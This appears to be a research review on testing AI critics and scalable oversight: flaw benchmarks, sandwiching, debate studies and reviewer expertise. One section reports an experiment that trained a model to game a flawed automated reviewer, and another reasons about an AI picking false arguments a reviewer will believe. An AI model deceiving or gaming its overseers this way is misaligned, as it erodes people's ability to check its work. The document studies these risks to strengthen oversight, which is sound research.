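Natural flaws avoid the artificiality of planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents 91 errors from 83 scientific manuscripts. The researchers who wrote the manuscripts had responded to 59 of the errors with published corrections and to the other 32 with retractions, which is good reason to think that the errors are real and that many of them matter.

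However, an error enters a collection like this only if someone notices it, reports it and persuades the authors to act. Duplicated figures account for 27 of the 91 errors. Only two errors concern the experimental setup, a category that includes missing controls. Missing controls are probably much more common in published work, but they seldom lead to a correction. A critic that is good at spotting duplicated figures would do well on this collection even if it were no help with the weaknesses that reviewers most often face.

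The collection also lists only one error for 76 of the 83 manuscripts, though many of those manuscripts probably contain other errors.

### How filtering changes the hit rate

Researchers often discard flaws that are too easy to find. McAleese and colleagues, for example, asked for bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries. Such a filter can considerably lower the critic's measured hit rate.

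Suppose there are 1,000 bugs. The critic catches half of them 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, so its average hit rate is 65%. If its tries are independent, the filter has the following effect.

| | Easier bugs | Harder bugs | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs at the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Critic's hit rate | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chance of at least one miss in three tries | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% | 60.4% |
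| Bugs kept | 136 | 468 | 604 |
| Kept bugs caught on a new try | 122 | 187 | 309 |
| Hit rate on the kept bugs | 90% | 40% | 51% |

The critic still catches each kind of bug at the same rate as before, but harder bugs now make up 78% of the set instead of 50%. If the researchers calculated the hit rate from the three filtering tries instead of running the critic again, it would be even lower, about 42%, because they had removed every bug the critic caught all three times.

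Now suppose that unassisted reviewers catch 50% of both kinds of bug. The critic beats them by 15 percentage points on the full set but by only about one on the filtered set, so the researchers might conclude that it is of little use. In practice, people often miss the same bugs as the critic, so their hit rate would also fall on the filtered set, but there is no reason to expect it to fall by the same amount. The filter also distorts comparisons between critics, because it lowers the score of the critic used for filtering more than that of a critic that misses different bugs. McAleese and colleagues twice updated the critic they gave contractors, so they had filtered some of their bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

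The opposite bias arises with natural flaws that a person has already caught. Suppose people catch half of all bugs 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 50%. If researchers keep only the bugs that one person caught, 80% of those will be of the easier kind. A second person of equal skill will catch 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of them. A critic that catches 65% of both kinds would be 15 points better than unassisted people across all bugs, but would look three points worse on this set. People had already caught the natural bugs in the CriticGPT study, which may partly explain why the critic's lead over people was smaller on them.

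Filtering can also change the mix of error types in the set. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, counted each type of error after every round of filtering. The filters removed a larger share of some types than others, so the final mix differed from what the AI models had originally written.

Filtering for difficulty can also concentrate mistakes in the ground truth. An AI model may miss a planted flaw because the flaw is subtle, or because it isn't actually a flaw. In the Tampered ML check, validators accepted 93% of the flaws in pairs that all three of the strongest models answered correctly, but only 66% in pairs that all three got wrong. If researchers kept only the hardest pairs, about a third of the remaining flaws would be doubtful.

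### Asking experts to annotate

Experts can annotate unaltered work and mark flaws that no one has reported before. For example, Recchia and colleagues selected 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the official answers. Two clinicians answered each question themselves and evaluated the model's reasoning, without seeing the official answer. They could look things up, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. At that rate, two opinions on every question take roughly 300 hours.

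Even so, individual clinicians agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. For 97 questions, neither clinician agreed with it. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether both clinicians were wrong, the official answer was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they marked these questions as unreliable and left them out of their evaluations.

That is a sensible precaution, but it biases the set towards human reviewers, just as collecting flaws that people have caught does. One clinician answered all 319 questions and agreed with the official answer on 52% of them, or about 166. All of those must be among the 222 questions that the researchers kept, so a human baseline calculated from the clinician's answers to the kept questions would be about 75% instead of 52%.

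The clinicians' expectations may also have affected their annotations. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model got only 20% of such questions right. After that, the clinician who answered every question agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians showed no such change. The questions before and after the announcement were different, which could also explain the shift, but annotators who expect errors may well find more of them.

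Disagreement is a problem in finer-grained annotation too. For another dataset, two doctors marked every sentence of AI-written arguments about surgery. Both found fault with 598 sentences, and only one found fault with another 479. Recchia and colleagues labelled the 479 ambiguous and excluded them from scoring. This keeps dubious flaws out of the ground truth, but it probably also removes many real ones that are hard to see. If both doctors overlooked a flaw, the sentence counts as correct, and a reviewer who finds the flaw is scored as wrong.

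### Running tests and other mechanical checks

For some work, a mechanical check can replace expert opinion. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert bugs into working solutions to programming-contest problems, and kept a buggy solution only if it failed the contest's tests. From these they selected 325 that GPT-4 then failed to recognise as flawed, and added correct solutions to 325 other problems. Once mechanical checks exist, they take little effort to run, and nobody's opinion affects the result.

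Two programmers reviewed each solution to check its original label. For 32 of the 650 problems, they disagreed with each other or with the label, and a university lecturer in computer science settled these cases. The researchers dropped two problems because the output depended on the version of the Python interpreter.

A failed test shows that a program is broken but often not where. Recchia and colleagues could score whether an AI model correctly called these programs flawed, but they had no record of the bugs to check its explanation against. Tests also cover only the inputs someone thought to include. If a program passes them all but fails in some rare case, a reviewer who correctly reports the problem will be counted as raising a false alarm. Formal proofs have a similar limit, because software can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is what the author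 meant to prove.

Sometimes experts dispute the rules behind the check. One of the datasets tests the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar that a program can verify. An experienced speaker objected to 18 of the 48 questions, arguing that neither of the two sentences to choose from was grammatical. A more senior expert defended the official answers, but explained that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

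### Real flaws missing from the ground truth

Whichever method researchers use, most items will contain some flaws the researchers don't know about. A reviewer who reports one will be scored as wrong, even though the report is true.

Counting real but unlisted flaws as false can reverse the result of a study. Suppose a paper contains one known flaw and several unknown ones. An unassisted reviewer reports the known flaw and makes one false complaint, so half of their reports match the ground truth. An assisted reviewer reports the known flaw and two real but unlisted ones, and makes one false complaint. Only a quarter of this reviewer's reports match the ground truth, although three quarters are true. AI critics usually lead reviewers to report more problems, so this error tends to count against assistance.

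The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. More than 400 of the other comments could point to anything from serious flaws to invented ones, because Litvak did not assess the flaws the papers already had.

Pairs like those in Tampered ML largely avoid this problem. Any flaw in the original proposal is normally in the tampered one too, so that flaw is no reason to prefer either. The original only has to be better than the tampered version. But reviewers seldom have an almost identical alternative to compare with. When Ebadian and colleagues had AI models rate each proposal separately, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than it had on pairs.

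Researchers can also measure hits and false alarms on different material. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a test of an AI system that looks for mistakes in AI papers. To estimate precision, the researchers judged all 316 problems the system reported in 60 published papers. To estimate recall, they planted 90 errors across 15 altered versions of five papers that team members had co-written. Judging the reported problems directly gives the system credit for real flaws that nobody had listed. But because the researchers measured precision on natural errors and recall on planted ones, the two figures don't describe performance on any single set of papers. The researchers were also judging the output of their own system.

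After the reviewers finish, the researchers can ask independent experts to judge whether each reported flaw missing from the ground truth is real. These experts shouldn't know whether a report came from an assisted or an unassisted reviewer. Removing the group labels may not be enough, because assisted reviewers often copy the critic's wording, so someone should first rewrite all the reports in a common style. The researchers can then add the confirmed flaws to the ground truth and rescore every reviewer against the longer list.

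A list of known flaws extended with reviewers' reports will still lack any flaw that no reviewer reported, so hit rates calculated from it will tend to be too high. Adjudicators will also agree less about these reports than about known flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that people comparing critiques agreed less when the code was unmodified and came with no description of a known bug.

### When adjudicators are no better than reviewers

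Adjudication works only if the adjudicators can tell true reports from false ones. If a critic's false claim persuades a reviewer, it may also persuade an adjudicator with the same training and the same amount of time. Hiding the study conditions from adjudicators does not prevent this.

Suppose that adjudicators accept 80% of true reports and 40% of false ones. Unassisted reviewers submit 20 true and 10 false reports of unlisted flaws, and the adjudicators accept 16 + 4 = 20. Assisted reviewers also submit 20 true reports, but 60 false ones, and the adjudicators accept 16 + 24 = 40. The extra false reports make the assisted reviewers appear to have found twice as many unlisted flaws, though both groups found 20.

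Requiring two adjudicators to agree would help if they made their mistakes independently. They would then accept about 14 reports from the unassisted reviewers and 22 from the assisted ones, which is still misleading, but less so than with one adjudicator. Requiring agreement would not help if both adjudicators accepted the same false claims.

Researchers can also test the adjudicators by mixing in reports that they already know to be true or false. If adjudicators accept a share h of the known true reports and a share f of the known false ones, and they accept A of the N real reports, then

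estimated number of true reports = (A − f × N) / (h − f).

In the example, the method gives (20 − 0.4 × 30) / 0.4 = 20 for the unassisted reviewers and (40 − 0.4 × 80) / 0.4 = 20 for the assisted ones, and both results are correct. The method assumes that the known false reports are as persuasive as the critic's own false claims. It also becomes unreliable as h, the rate at which adjudicators accept true reports, approaches f, the rate at which they accept false ones, because their decisions then no longer help distinguish the two.

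It is better to give adjudicators an advantage the reviewers lacked, such as much more time, the unaltered original, the ability to run the code, or help from the author of the work. Sandwiching experiments, which test oversight methods on tasks where the AI outperforms the reviewer, likewise depend on experts who can still check the result.

Expertise alone may not qualify someone to judge an AI model's critiques. A later version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with a single clinician on the medical questions. The clinician identified the same error as the reference annotation in 34% of the flawed answers, and the best model did so in 80%. Another AI model decided which descriptions matched and may have favoured a certain style of explanation. Even so, the gap is so large that a lone clinician would be a poor choice to judge the model's critiques.

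### A checklist for planted flaws

Planting flaws is still the most practical method for many studies, because it lets researchers control how many there are and where they appear. A study that uses this method should meet five conditions.

- **The flaws are realistic.** They should resemble mistakes that authors or AI models make in this kind of work, and the edits should leave no traces. Researchers should report any filter they used to remove easy flaws, name the critic they filtered against, and run that critic again for the final results.
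- **The flaws are consequential.** A competent reviewer should want to know about each one. If an edit only makes the work slightly less clear, or replaces one defensible choice with another, it should not count as a flaw.
- **A second person has checked every flaw.** This person should look at the item before learning what the flaw is. Checking a sample gives an estimate of how many flaws are bad but doesn't remove the rest.
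- **Untouched items are mixed in.** Without them, there is no way to measure false alarms. Some should contain harmless edits, so that reviewers can't succeed by spotting altered text, and experts should screen all of them for natural flaws.
- **The base rate is stated.** Researchers should report what share of the items contain a planted flaw and what they told reviewers about that share, since people who expect more errors may report more.

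## Sandwiching experiments and what they can show

The reviewers in OpenAI's experiments could mostly recognise a flaw once someone had pointed it out. Cases where reviewers lack the knowledge or skill to recognise a flaw even then are harder to study, because researchers can't score the reviewers if nobody can check the AI's output.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that an AI system does better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and the experts grade the result only afterward. For example, people who can't program might supervise an AI that writes short functions, or people who speak only English one that translates into French.

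The less capable group is in the position everyone would be in with an AI more capable than any human. They have a powerful system they can't fully trust and no easy way to tell whether its answers are right. In a sandwiching experiment, though, experts can catch the group's mistakes before they do harm.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a two-loop procedure. In the inner loop, the non-experts try repeatedly to make the AI do the task well, until they are convinced that they have succeeded. They may not consult the experts or read anything the experts have written. The experts then compare the result with an AI that they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the method of supervision and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether methods of this kind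 work, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do. The researchers want a method that succeeds on the first attempt, because with a superhuman AI there would be no experts to run the outer loop.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version at the AI company Anthropic. Their reviewers answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students, and others came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the reviewers had only five minutes per question.

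Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and could restart the conversation if they suspected its earlier statements had led it to a mistake. Bowman and colleagues also combined the reviewers' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
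|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of people with the AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Each condition had only 100 questions, so chance could shift the assisted scores by up to about eight points either way. Their ten-point lead over the best AI-alone score is therefore real but imprecise. These estimates also come from very few people.

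The table covers only four of the five people on each set, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person per set who did far better unaided than the rest (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and better than the AI. Sandwiching requires participants who are weaker than the AI, so these two didn't qualify. But leaving them out removes the people assistance was least likely to help. Even if they had been included and had gained nothing, the average gain over working alone would still have been about 15 points on MMLU, instead of 18, and 23 on QuALITY, instead of 28.

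The reviewers developed ways to check the assistant's answers by questioning it. On MMLU, some asked about individual facts before asking for an answer, so that the conversation wouldn't start from a false answer. Others asked whether each answer option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. They learned to trust the assistant on historical facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

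Participants became overconfident when they used the assistant. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, the answer was wrong 19% of the time. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

### The parts of the loop that nobody ran

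This experiment is often cited as the first test of sandwiching, but it left out most of the procedure.

| Part of the proposal | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Non-experts get work out of a more knowledgeable AI | They did, through conversation |
| Non-experts retrain or alter the AI | They could not |
| Non-experts decide for themselves when to trust their method | They saw the right answer after every question |
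| Experts grade the result | An existing answer key took their place |
| Experts supervise the same AI, for comparison | Published estimates of expert scores took their place |
| Researchers improve the method and try again | They tested one method once |

Showing reviewers the right answer after each question is the most serious departure, because it lets them drop a line of questioning that keeps leading to mistakes. With a superhuman AI, nobody could tell which lines those were. The reviewers' accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of their assisted work, so they may have gained little from the feedback. But they may have learned what they needed from the first few questions. Bowman and colleagues planned to let people practise on a different task in future.

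It is also unclear whether the MMLU version was a sandwiching experiment. With a simple prompt, the AI scored the same as the people, and with the best prompting method it only matched their combined vote. The people and the AI presumably knew different things, which would explain why they did better together. That result is useful, but it is closer to two equals pooling their knowledge than to a weaker party supervising a stronger one. The AI was clearly ahead only on the timed reading questions, where the researchers had created its advantage by limiting the reviewers' reading time.

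### Real ignorance and imposed handicaps

Researchers can make a reviewer weaker than the AI by choosing a subject the reviewer doesn't know, as with the MMLU questions. They can also handicap someone who could otherwise do the task, by hiding the text or allowing too little time to read it.

Handicaps are convenient because researchers can decide how large the gap should be, and ground truth is easy to establish, since anyone who reads the whole story becomes an expert on it. *Automation collapse*, an essay on using AI systems to do safety research, describes a version of this method for training. People with extra context check a set of data, and researchers then test whether an AI can reproduce their results using feedback from people who lacked that context.

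Not having read a text is different from being unable to understand it. If a reviewer needs to know whether a character attended a party and the assistant supplies a quotation, the reviewer can find it in the story and read the lines around it to get the answer. But when the question is whether two drugs are safe together and the assistant quotes a pharmacology textbook, the reviewer may confirm that the quotation is genuine and still not know whether it applies to the patient.

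The QuALITY reviewers' most reliable strategy was to ask the assistant for a quotation and check it against the story. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, they could search the story for the names it mentioned. On MMLU, people sometimes accepted confident false claims because they couldn't check them. Assistance helped more on QuALITY, and reviewers' confidence there was closer to their accuracy. The two question sets differ in many other ways, so these results aren't proof, but they are what one would expect if handicapped reviewers can easily verify an answer once they know where to look.

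Experiments that handicap reviewers therefore mostly test whether an AI can direct a reviewer's attention. This is useful to know because much ordinary reviewing fails for lack of time. These experiments are less informative about work that a reviewer still wouldn't understand after a week of study. The graduate-level science questions that Recchia and colleagues used are closer to that case.

### Debates of one turn and more

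In the Bowman experiment the assistant was trying to help. Other researchers have used debate, in which two parties argue for opposing answers and a reviewer decides who is right. One party always defends a false answer, so the reviewer faces the kind of misleading argument that an untrustworthy AI might produce. Supporters of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

The first results with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired freelance writers to stand in for the AI. For each question about a QuALITY story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each using up to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a reviewer chose their answer. The 194 reviewers, recruited online, had 90 seconds with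 the story and whatever help their condition provided.

Reviewers were most accurate when they saw the extracts without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. Those who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who had ignored them. Haste might explain why the arguments didn't help, but in a pilot, giving people 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference.

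Parrish and colleagues suspected that the two arguments had failed because neither included a rebuttal of the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments, allowed five minutes per judgement and kept only the better half of their reviewers. People who saw the extracts and both rounds of argument chose correctly 72.2% of the time and wrongly 20.7% of the time, and abstained on the rest. People who saw only the extracts chose correctly 74.8% of the time and wrongly 17.5% of the time. When the researchers changed the scoring to remove the benefit of guessing, the difference nearly disappeared. The arguments had no statistically significant effects.

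Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters could read a text that the reviewer could not see. Reviewers judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being right. Debate worked better and consultancy worse when skilled humans did the arguing instead of AI models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later found that debates between AI models helped both human and AI reviewers in a similar set-up, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the reviewers' accuracy.

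The studies differed in more than debate length, so they do not establish that debates help only if they are long enough. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with no arguments, whereas Michael and colleagues compared it with advice that was wrong half the time. Debate could easily beat such advice without being better than no arguments. Reviewers in the earlier studies could also search the story themselves, and arguments can add little if a reviewer can already find the relevant passage. Reviewers in the later studies depended on the debaters for their evidence.

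Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained AI models to argue for one turn or for two and found that an AI judge was equally accurate on both, which gives no support to the idea that the length of a debate matters. They also compared one-turn debate with a pair of consultants, one for each answer. In both cases the judge saw two independent arguments side by side, but it was more accurate when the models had learned to argue by competing against each other. The way debaters are trained may therefore matter more than the number of turns.

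All these studies ask the reviewer to choose between answers, exactly one of which is right. This makes the studies easy to score. It also prevents a reviewer's tendency to report flaws from confounding the results, because the reviewer only picks an answer. Someone who reviews a single program or paper has no guarantee that it contains an error.

### Recording what people believed beforehand

A reviewer who picks the right answer after a debate may have known it already. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore had reviewers answer both before and after the debate. Each reviewer saw two statements about a scientific or technical development that most people know little about, such as fusion power or the 3D printing of organs. They chose the statement they believed and said how confident they were. They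 then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each, and chose again. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

In the study's main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, after a correction for multiple tests). Accuracy hardly changed with a single AI consultant that might argue for either statement. The study had 507 participants, but they were split across five conditions. The reviewer counts below are those that fit the published percentages.

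| Condition | Reviewers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, later followed by group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later followed by discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The headline result comes from the first row, where 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. That group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused them and they had guessed the second time, their score would still have risen to about 50%. People who were guessing would also get 53 out of 92 fairly often. The difference of about nine points between this group's final score and the consultant group's is also within the range of chance.

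The next two rows strengthen the case. The people in those groups also read a debate and answered again on their own before any discussion. Across all three groups, correct answers rose from 157 out of 324 (48%) to 190 (59%). A final score of 59% from that many people is unlikely to be due to chance. Debate probably helped, but by about ten points rather than sixteen, and four in ten people still answered incorrectly.

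Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. After a debate about one claim on supersonic aircraft, for instance, a reviewer might judge a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% (95% interval for the second figure, 49% to 67%), but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers take the similarity between 58.4% and 57.6% as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the interval for the difference between the two runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are equally compatible with no transfer.

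Expert evaluation is also weak in this experiment. The researchers wrote the true statements from reliable sources and invented the false ones, and no subject specialist checked either set.

### Weaker AI models in place of people

Experiments with people take weeks to set up, and researchers often need several attempts to get the details right. Some researchers have therefore suggested artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker AI model takes the place of the non-expert, so that a trial takes only hours. A small model might judge a debate between two large ones, or a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read a whole book.

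When a weaker version of a model supervises a stronger one, the two may have no conflict of interest. If the stronger model is better and is trying to help, the weaker one should always accept its answer, and the experiment doesn't test supervision. Debate avoids this problem because one side has to argue for a falsehood. For other methods, researchers have to build in some reason for the weaker model to distrust the stronger one.

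AI reviewers may not behave enough like people to stand in for them. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several AI models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A researcher who had used only Gemma would have concluded that debate is harmful.

However, these models mostly knew the answers already, while the people were close to guessing. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some models to hold a mistaken or correct view of the topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. GPT-4o then gained seven points from the debates and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, about as much as the people did, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. After reading the debate, its copies told to hold the correct view became slightly more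 accurate and those told to hold the mistaken view became slightly less accurate, as if each had found support for its assigned view. The paper's title therefore draws too sharp a contrast, since some AI reviewers responded much as people did.

A model told to hold a belief may also behave differently from a person who holds it. The prompt told the models to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, and a model might resolve that tension in ways that people would not. Ordinary ignorance is also hard to imitate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

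Artificial sandwiching helps researchers discard bad procedures and find faults in an interface before they pay anyone to use it. They can't use it to estimate how much a method would help people unless they have first shown that the particular model responds as people do to the same items.

### From one success to a general claim

A sandwiching experiment succeeds if non-experts using a new method come close to expert accuracy. Success shows that the method bridged the gap between those particular reviewers and that AI on that task. If the reviewers and items were a fair sample, the method should also work for similar people on similar items. Three further claims need assumptions the experiment can't test.

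A sandwiching experiment cannot show that a method works where no expert can check the results. Experts have already mastered every task in these experiments, and such tasks may be easier to supervise than others. They tend to have settled answers and textbooks, and the AI has probably trained on similar material. Bowman and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their assistant had to some extent been trained to do what they asked of it. Researchers also use the experts' grades to decide which methods to develop further. Without grades, they would have to settle on the right method without knowing that it was right.

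The second claim is that the method works against an AI that has learned to exploit the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer believes 30% of the false arguments they see. If an AI makes honest mistakes, 30% of them get through. But suppose an AI facing the same reviewer can think of eight false arguments, each with an independent 30% chance of convincing the reviewer, and can predict which ones will. It then has a convincing one available 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% of the time. Experiments with a helpful assistant measure something like the 30% figure, and debates with assigned positions mostly do too. Carro and colleagues accept that their results concern the average case, not the worst case.

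The third claim is that the method works across a wider gap. Cotra argues that if the same method works in several subjects, for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when the AI goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. That is reasonable for a small step. For larger steps, many researchers hope to proceed in stages, with weaker systems overseeing stronger ones, which then oversee still stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this bootstrapping. But errors can build up along the chain. If oversight had a 95% chance of working at each stage, independently of the others, it would work at all ten stages of a ten-stage chain only about 60% of the time.

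Defenders of sandwiching mostly accept these limits, but reply that failures are informative even if successes aren't conclusive. A method that can't help people supervise a chatbot on exam questions is unlikely to help them supervise a system far more capable than they are, and it is better to learn this while experts can still detect the failure. Sandwiching also gives researchers a number to improve, which purely theoretical work on supervision doesn't.

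A failed sandwiching experiment shows only that one version of a method didn't work in one set-up. Parrish and colleagues got null results for debate twice and warned that their set-up might be to blame. Later studies with a different information gap and a different comparison found that debate helped, so the null results didn't justify abandoning debate in 2022. Progress is also hard to measure across studies that each use their own comparison. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that experiments designed around debate don't carry over to other methods, and proposes a common score for comparing them.

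### Rewarding the AI for fooling the reviewer

Researchers can do most about the second of the three gaps in the argument, because they can train an AI to exploit the reviewer and see what happens. This approach is called incentivised reward hacking. If a supervision method still works when the AI is rewarded for defeating it, that is much better evidence than success with a cooperative AI.

One project tried this with a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue and another guesses which words on the table it refers to. A small language model, Llama 2 7B, gave the clues. A fixed program did the guessing, starting with the word most similar to the clue and stopping when it hit a forbidden word. A clue's true score was the number of good words the program guessed before stopping.

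Short programs, each with a known flaw, also stood in for the human reviewers. A "negligent" reviewer missed two of the four forbidden words and so overrated some clues. The researchers trained the clue-giver to earn high ratings from this reviewer. In some runs, they also rewarded it for clues that a flawless reviewer would have rated lower.

Without the extra reward, the clues had an average true score of 2.78, and the negligent reviewer rated them at 4.22. With the reward, the true score fell by more than a third, to 1.73, but the rating fell only to 4.00, so anyone watching the ratings would have seen almost no change.

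The researchers then added a critic, a second model that named forbidden words the guesser might pick too early. The clue-giver had to list its target words. The reviewer only had to check the critic's claims instead of searching for the problem, which removed the effect of negligence. The true score was 2.95 without the extra reward and 2.87 with it, and the reviewer's verdicts were right 91% of the time in both cases.

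The critic helped less with a "biased" reviewer, which underestimated how similar some forbidden words were to the clue even when it checked them. That reviewer's verdicts were right 72% of the time, falling to 65% when the clue-giver had a reason to exploit the bias. The critic could make up for a reviewer's failure to check words, but not for its poor judgment of the words it checked. The first problem is like that of a reviewer who is short of time, and the second is like that of one who doesn't understand the subject.

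These reviewers were a few lines of code with flaws the researchers had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people could be fooled. The critic also had no incentive to mislead. A study with people could supply one by collecting many false critiques, finding which ones pilot reviewers believe most often, and mixing those with true critiques in the assisted condition.

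## Novice, expert and practised reviewers

Novices have more to gain from an AI critic because they miss more flaws on their own, but they are less able to reject a false critique. Experts can check the critic's claims, but may already have found most of the flaws it reports.

In an invented example, a novice and an expert each review 100 flawed and 100 sound items. Unaided, the novice catches 30 flaws and raises 15 false alarms, while the expert catches 75 and raises 10. When the critic reports a real flaw, the novice accepts it 90% of the time and the expert 95%. When it reports a flaw in a sound item, the novice accepts it 60% of the time and the expert 15%. If the critic reports nothing, both do as well as they would alone. A good critic finds 70 of the flaws and wrongly reports flaws in 40 sound items. A poor one finds 30 and wrongly reports flaws in 80.

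| Correct verdicts (of 200) | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 115 | 165 |
| With the good critic | 139 | 177 |
| With the poor critic | 97 | 167 |

The good critic helps the novice twice as much as it helps the expert. The poor critic hardly affects the expert but leaves the novice worse off than having no critic. A study that tested only one of these reviewers would therefore be misleading about how the critics affect the other.

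Medical studies weakly support both halves of this pattern. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI assistance raised the share of cancers found from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents. The consultants' share rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. But the 95% interval for their gain runs up to 6.4 points, so they may have gained as much as the junior residents.

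*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers saw false AI marks on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without the marks.

### Programmers reviewing an AI agent's code

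In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues compared how well programmers of different ability reviewed code that looked finished but was sometimes wrong. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three, with an AI coding agent that wrote the code. In each round, one program was correct, one failed the supplied checks, and one passed the checks despite a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read, edit and run the code or question the agent, but they had no separate critic, so the study does not measure how much critiques help reviewers.

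One silent defect made a program that totalled gym members' charges ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The reviews of all 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded result ended as follows.

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
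| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer never produced any evidence of the defect. A critic that named the right thing to test might have helped with these, but perhaps less with the five in which the programmer saw the evidence and misread it.

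Programmers who rated themselves beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, compared with 23 intermediates. Each person did two tasks, so the percentages correspond to roughly 2 successes in 12, 18 in 46 and 8 in 14, and one more success would have raised the beginners' rate to 25%. Even if every task counted as an independent trial, the 95% intervals would run from 5% to 45% for beginners and from 33% to 79% for advanced programmers.

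The tasks also differed more than the groups did. Participants resolved the easiest defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8%, so six beginners could do badly just because they were given harder tasks. Across all 36 people, the correlation between proficiency and success was 0.34 (p = .041). That is modest evidence that better programmers miss fewer silent defects, but it doesn't establish how many fewer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* split ten radiology residents into two groups of five and treated the comparison as exploratory, and groups of six and seven call for the same caution.

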